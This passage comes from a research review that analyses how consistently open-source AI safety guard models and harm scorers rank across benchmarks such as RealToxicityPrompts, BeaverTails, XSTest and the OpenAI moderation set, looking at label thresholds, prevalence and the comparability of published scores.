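In a larger comparison, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 open guards on 79,331 texts and reported that the rankings were consistent across sources. But RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of sentence openings mentioned earlier, supplied 85% of the texts and all of the safe ones. The rest came from BeaverTails, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, a set of requests that chatbots should refuse.

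The paper gives each guard's recall by source but no correlations. Eleven of the 14 guards are built on language models that generate text, and the other three are small classifiers for hate, politeness or general toxicity, much like the tools developers once used for online comments.

| Sources compared, by recall | All 14 guards | The 11 larger guards |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails | 0.65 | 0.94 |
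| RealToxicityPrompts and HarmBench | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| RealToxicityPrompts and StrongREJECT | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The 11 larger guards rank in almost the same order on web text and elicited questions, but the small classifiers do not follow this pattern. EthicalEye, for example, comes third on RealToxicityPrompts, with a recall of 71%, but catches only 31% of the items in BeaverTails and 7% of those in HarmBench.

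Qwen3Guard-4B causes most of the disagreement with StrongREJECT. Leaving it out raises the last correlation in the table from 0.32 to 0.80. It caught every HarmBench request but only 84 of StrongREJECT's 154, while five other guards each caught all 154. Harsh and colleagues suggest that biases specific to each data set are responsible. Because the drop is so large and the requests are similar, it could also come from a fault in how the test read the guard's output.

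These figures are the best evidence for stable rankings, but they measure only recall, which favours guards that flag readily. Qwen3Guard-4B, for example, ranks first when "controversial" counts as unsafe but would rank tenth if it counted as safe.

The labels on RealToxicityPrompts are also doubtful. They come from Perspective scores, which the researchers averaged over each sentence opening and its continuation. A text counts as unsafe if its average for any of seven kinds of toxicity exceeds 0.5. According to the paper, the guards judged only prompts, so a guard may have lost recall for toxicity in a continuation it never received.

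Harsh and colleagues tried other cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7 and found the ranking stable. That holds for the top three guards by recall. By F1, the order changes almost completely:

| Guard | F1 with a cut-off of 0.3 | Rank | F1 with a cut-off of 0.7 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 0.819 | 1 | 0.494 | 10 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 0.756 | 2 | 0.525 | 8 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.692 | 6 | 0.553 | 1 |
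| DynaGuard | 0.672 | 8 | 0.550 | 2 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.495 | 11 | 0.545 | 3 |

The two rankings of the 14 guards have a correlation of 0.13, even though the texts and the guards' verdicts are the same in both columns. Raising the cut-off makes the labels more lenient, which reduces the share of items labelled harmful from 91% to 24%. Relabelling one collection can therefore change a ranking as much as moving to a different collection.

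### Why a stable average proves little

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) removes differences in prevalence by drawing 198 to 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, with about half of each sample harmful. It gives every general-purpose model the same instructions. The benchmarks are BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuardTest's parent collection, Aegis, ToxiGen, a set of moral judgements called Ethics, and ToxiChat, which is derived from Reddit and is unrelated to ToxicChat.

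Hu ranked five general-purpose models by their overall F1, then dropped each benchmark in turn and ranked the models again. The order never changed, so the correlation with the full ranking was always 1.0.

This result is weak evidence about whether single benchmarks agree, because any two of these rankings share most of their data. If one model leads another by an average of *L* points across seven equally sized benchmarks, its total lead is 7*L*, so dropping one benchmark can reverse the order only if the model leads by more than 7*L* on that benchmark. Gemma-2-9B is 3.2 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on average, so the pair would swap only if Gemma led by over 22 points on the dropped benchmark, and its largest lead is about 14. For the other pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, the required lead is at least 35 points.

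The published error rates show what happens on single benchmarks. The table gives accuracy, calculated from each model's misses and false alarms.

| Model | All seven benchmarks | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 75.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 69.0% | 89.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 49.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 60.5% | 51.5% |

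OLMo ranks last on BeaverTails, where it does no better than chance, but second on XSTest. The correlation between the two benchmarks is −0.10, even though they have the same prevalence and the models had the same instructions. OLMo rarely flags anything, so it misses 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails but does better on the XSTest questions that look alarming but are safe.

The benchmarks also agree on some rankings. Llama-3.1-8B is last on six of the seven because it flags nearly everything, and Gemma is first or tied for first on six. Large differences between models tend to hold across benchmarks, but smaller ones often don't.

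Even the order of the answer options can affect the ranking. In Hu's instructions, option A meant flagging a text and option B meant not flagging it. On XSTest, swapping the two letters cut Llama's false-positive rate from 97% to 33% and moved Gemma from third to first among the four models tested this way.

Hu also ran four dedicated guards on the same items, using each guard's own input format and leaving out Ethics.

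| Model | False-positive rate | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis guard, 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Six general-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |

All four guards raise fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, and this held whichever benchmark Hu dropped. But Llama-3.1-8B raises that average, and the other five general-purpose models wrongly flag about 23% of safe items on average. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the six, wrongly flagged about 20% of safe items and missed 9% of harmful ones, making it more accurate overall than any of the four guards except WildGuard. Hu treats these results as indicative because they mix runs at different numerical precision.

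WildGuard and the Aegis guard were trained on data related to the benchmarks that share their names, which gives each guard an advantage on that benchmark. The paper's tables average the guards' errors across benchmarks, so rank correlations can't be calculated from them. However, Hu released every verdict, so other researchers could calculate the correlations on balanced data.

### Instability in the middle of the ranking

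*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses five benchmarks that measure how often chatbots give harmful answers. Each benchmark has its own prompts and its own scorer, a language model instructed to judge answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected 13 chatbots' answers to all five sets of prompts and had every scorer judge every answer, which gives 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Comparing the chatbots' rankings across these combinations can show whether the prompts or the scorers' labels do more to change a ranking.

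Changing the scorer affected the measured rate of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts. The median standard deviation of that rate was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. The pattern held for 8 of the 13 chatbots, and the researchers call it suggestive because their sample is small.

Five scorers gave very different results on the same answers to prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark. The benchmark's own scorer labeled 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four labeled about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of their rankings because it barely distinguished between the chatbots.

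In the remaining 20 combinations, the safest and least safe chatbots mostly kept their places. Gemma-2-9B was always among the three safest, and two chatbots modified to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. Rankings in the middle varied much more. A chatbot adapted for finance moved across nine places, and a medical one across six.

Agreement also varied by type of harm. The average correlation between the benchmarks' rankings of the chatbots was 0.85 for adult content and 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, and 0.29 for privacy. Many of the disputed answers discussed a sensitive topic without giving usable help, and the scorers applied different rules to them.

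These rankings are of chatbots, so they can't show directly how guards would rank. They are most comparable to rankings on response benchmarks for guards, because a scorer does much the same job as an output guard or an annotator. If labels affect guards in a similar way, who labelled a benchmark may affect a ranking more than who wrote its prompts. Harsh and colleagues' change of cut-off also supports this.

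The stability at the top and bottom of chatbot rankings may not carry over to guards. In the Qwen Team's results, WildGuard has the second-best average of the seven guards but comes last on the OpenAI set. A chatbot that refuses everything looks safe on every benchmark that counts harmful answers, but a guard that flags everything loses points on any benchmark that includes safe items.

### When two scores are comparable

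Some changes in order come from comparing figures that never belonged together. Mozilla.ai keeps a registry of guard scores whose software decides which ones may share a column. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if five things match:

- the revision of the data set
- the mapping of its labels to safe and harmful
- the metric
- the rule for setting the threshold
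- the harness, meaning the software and settings that ran the test

The registry also records where each number came from and whether the guard had trained on the data set. It shows a missing score as a dash rather than a zero, so an untested guard can't look like one that failed.

Published results show why these conditions matter. Nandwana and colleagues at Roblox report an F1 of 84.8 for ShieldGemma on BeaverTails, while the Qwen Team reports 62.4 for the 9-billion-parameter version and 67.6 for the larger one. Both papers report 84.4 for WildGuard. ShieldGemma therefore scores just above WildGuard in one paper and far below it in the other, on what appears to be the same benchmark. A different guideline or threshold could explain the discrepancy, since ShieldGemma takes its policy as part of its input.

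Artificial Analysis limits this problem by giving every guard the same 7,232 prompts and publishing all its instructions. The instructions still differ between guards, because some run with their built-in format while others need a written policy, which the firm supplied. For ShieldGemma, it wrote a single guideline that covers more than the guard's four advertised categories. ShieldGemma's score therefore partly reflects that guideline, and another tester's guideline could give it a different rank.

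WildGuard's scores on the OpenAI set show how a mismatch can arise without any difference in the guard. Mozilla.ai's page for WildGuard gives it an F1 of 0.816, while the Qwen Team reports 72.1. Neither source explains the gap, but the registry's decimals suggest that Mozilla.ai may have used a sample with a higher share of harmful texts. WildGuard's false-positive rate on OR-Bench, 0.789474, is exactly 225 out of 285, and the rates for three other guards also correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 285. If Mozilla.ai also sampled 285 texts from the OpenAI set, all four guards' F1 scores are consistent with 142 harmful texts, about half the sample. The set's usual 31% would give only 88 harmful texts, too few for Llama Guard's score in the registry, which requires at least 103 correct detections.

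An equal split between harmful and safe texts could account for the whole gap. If WildGuard caught 120 of the 142 harmful texts and wrongly flagged 32 of the 143 safe ones, its F1 would be 0.816. At 31% prevalence, the same recall and false-positive rate would give an F1 of 0.72, which matches the Qwen Team's figure. Two other pairs of counts would also produce 0.816, so this explanation is likely but not certain. It doesn't explain WildGuard's high score on WildGuardMix, which would fall by only about a point if adjusted to WildGuardTest's prevalence.

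The registry also allows a small comparison of guards at equal prevalence. It has scores from the same harness for a successor to the guard from Inan and colleagues (apparently the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3) and for the guards on the pages *gpt-oss-safeguard* and *HarmAug-Guard*. HarmAug-Guard is a small classifier trained to imitate a much larger one.

| Guard | OpenAI set | WildGuardMix | Aegis |
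|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.765 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.825 | 0.916 | 0.776 |
| WildGuard | 0.816 | 0.956 | 0.861 |
| HarmAug-Guard | 0.815 | 0.958 | 0.816 |

The guards rank in exactly the opposite order on WildGuardMix and the OpenAI set, a rank correlation of −1. The correlation between WildGuardMix and Aegis is 0.8. Both correlations have the same signs as those for the Qwen Team's seven guards. The scores are consistent with half of each sample being harmful, so differences in the share of harmful examples are unlikely to have caused the reversal.

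However, the rankings of four guards would exactly reverse by chance one time in 24, and WildGuard and HarmAug-Guard are nearly tied on both sets. WildGuard also had an advantage on WildGuardMix because it was trained on that dataset's training split. Balancing the samples affects the rankings too. If 31% of the OpenAI prompts were harmful, as in the full set, the guards' likely error rates would put gpt-oss-safeguard last instead of second, and the correlation with WildGuardMix would be about −0.2.

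The registry's rules don't fully ensure that the scores in this table are comparable either. The registry lists the revision of all these data sets as "unspecified", so two scores could pass the check even if they came from different versions of a data set.
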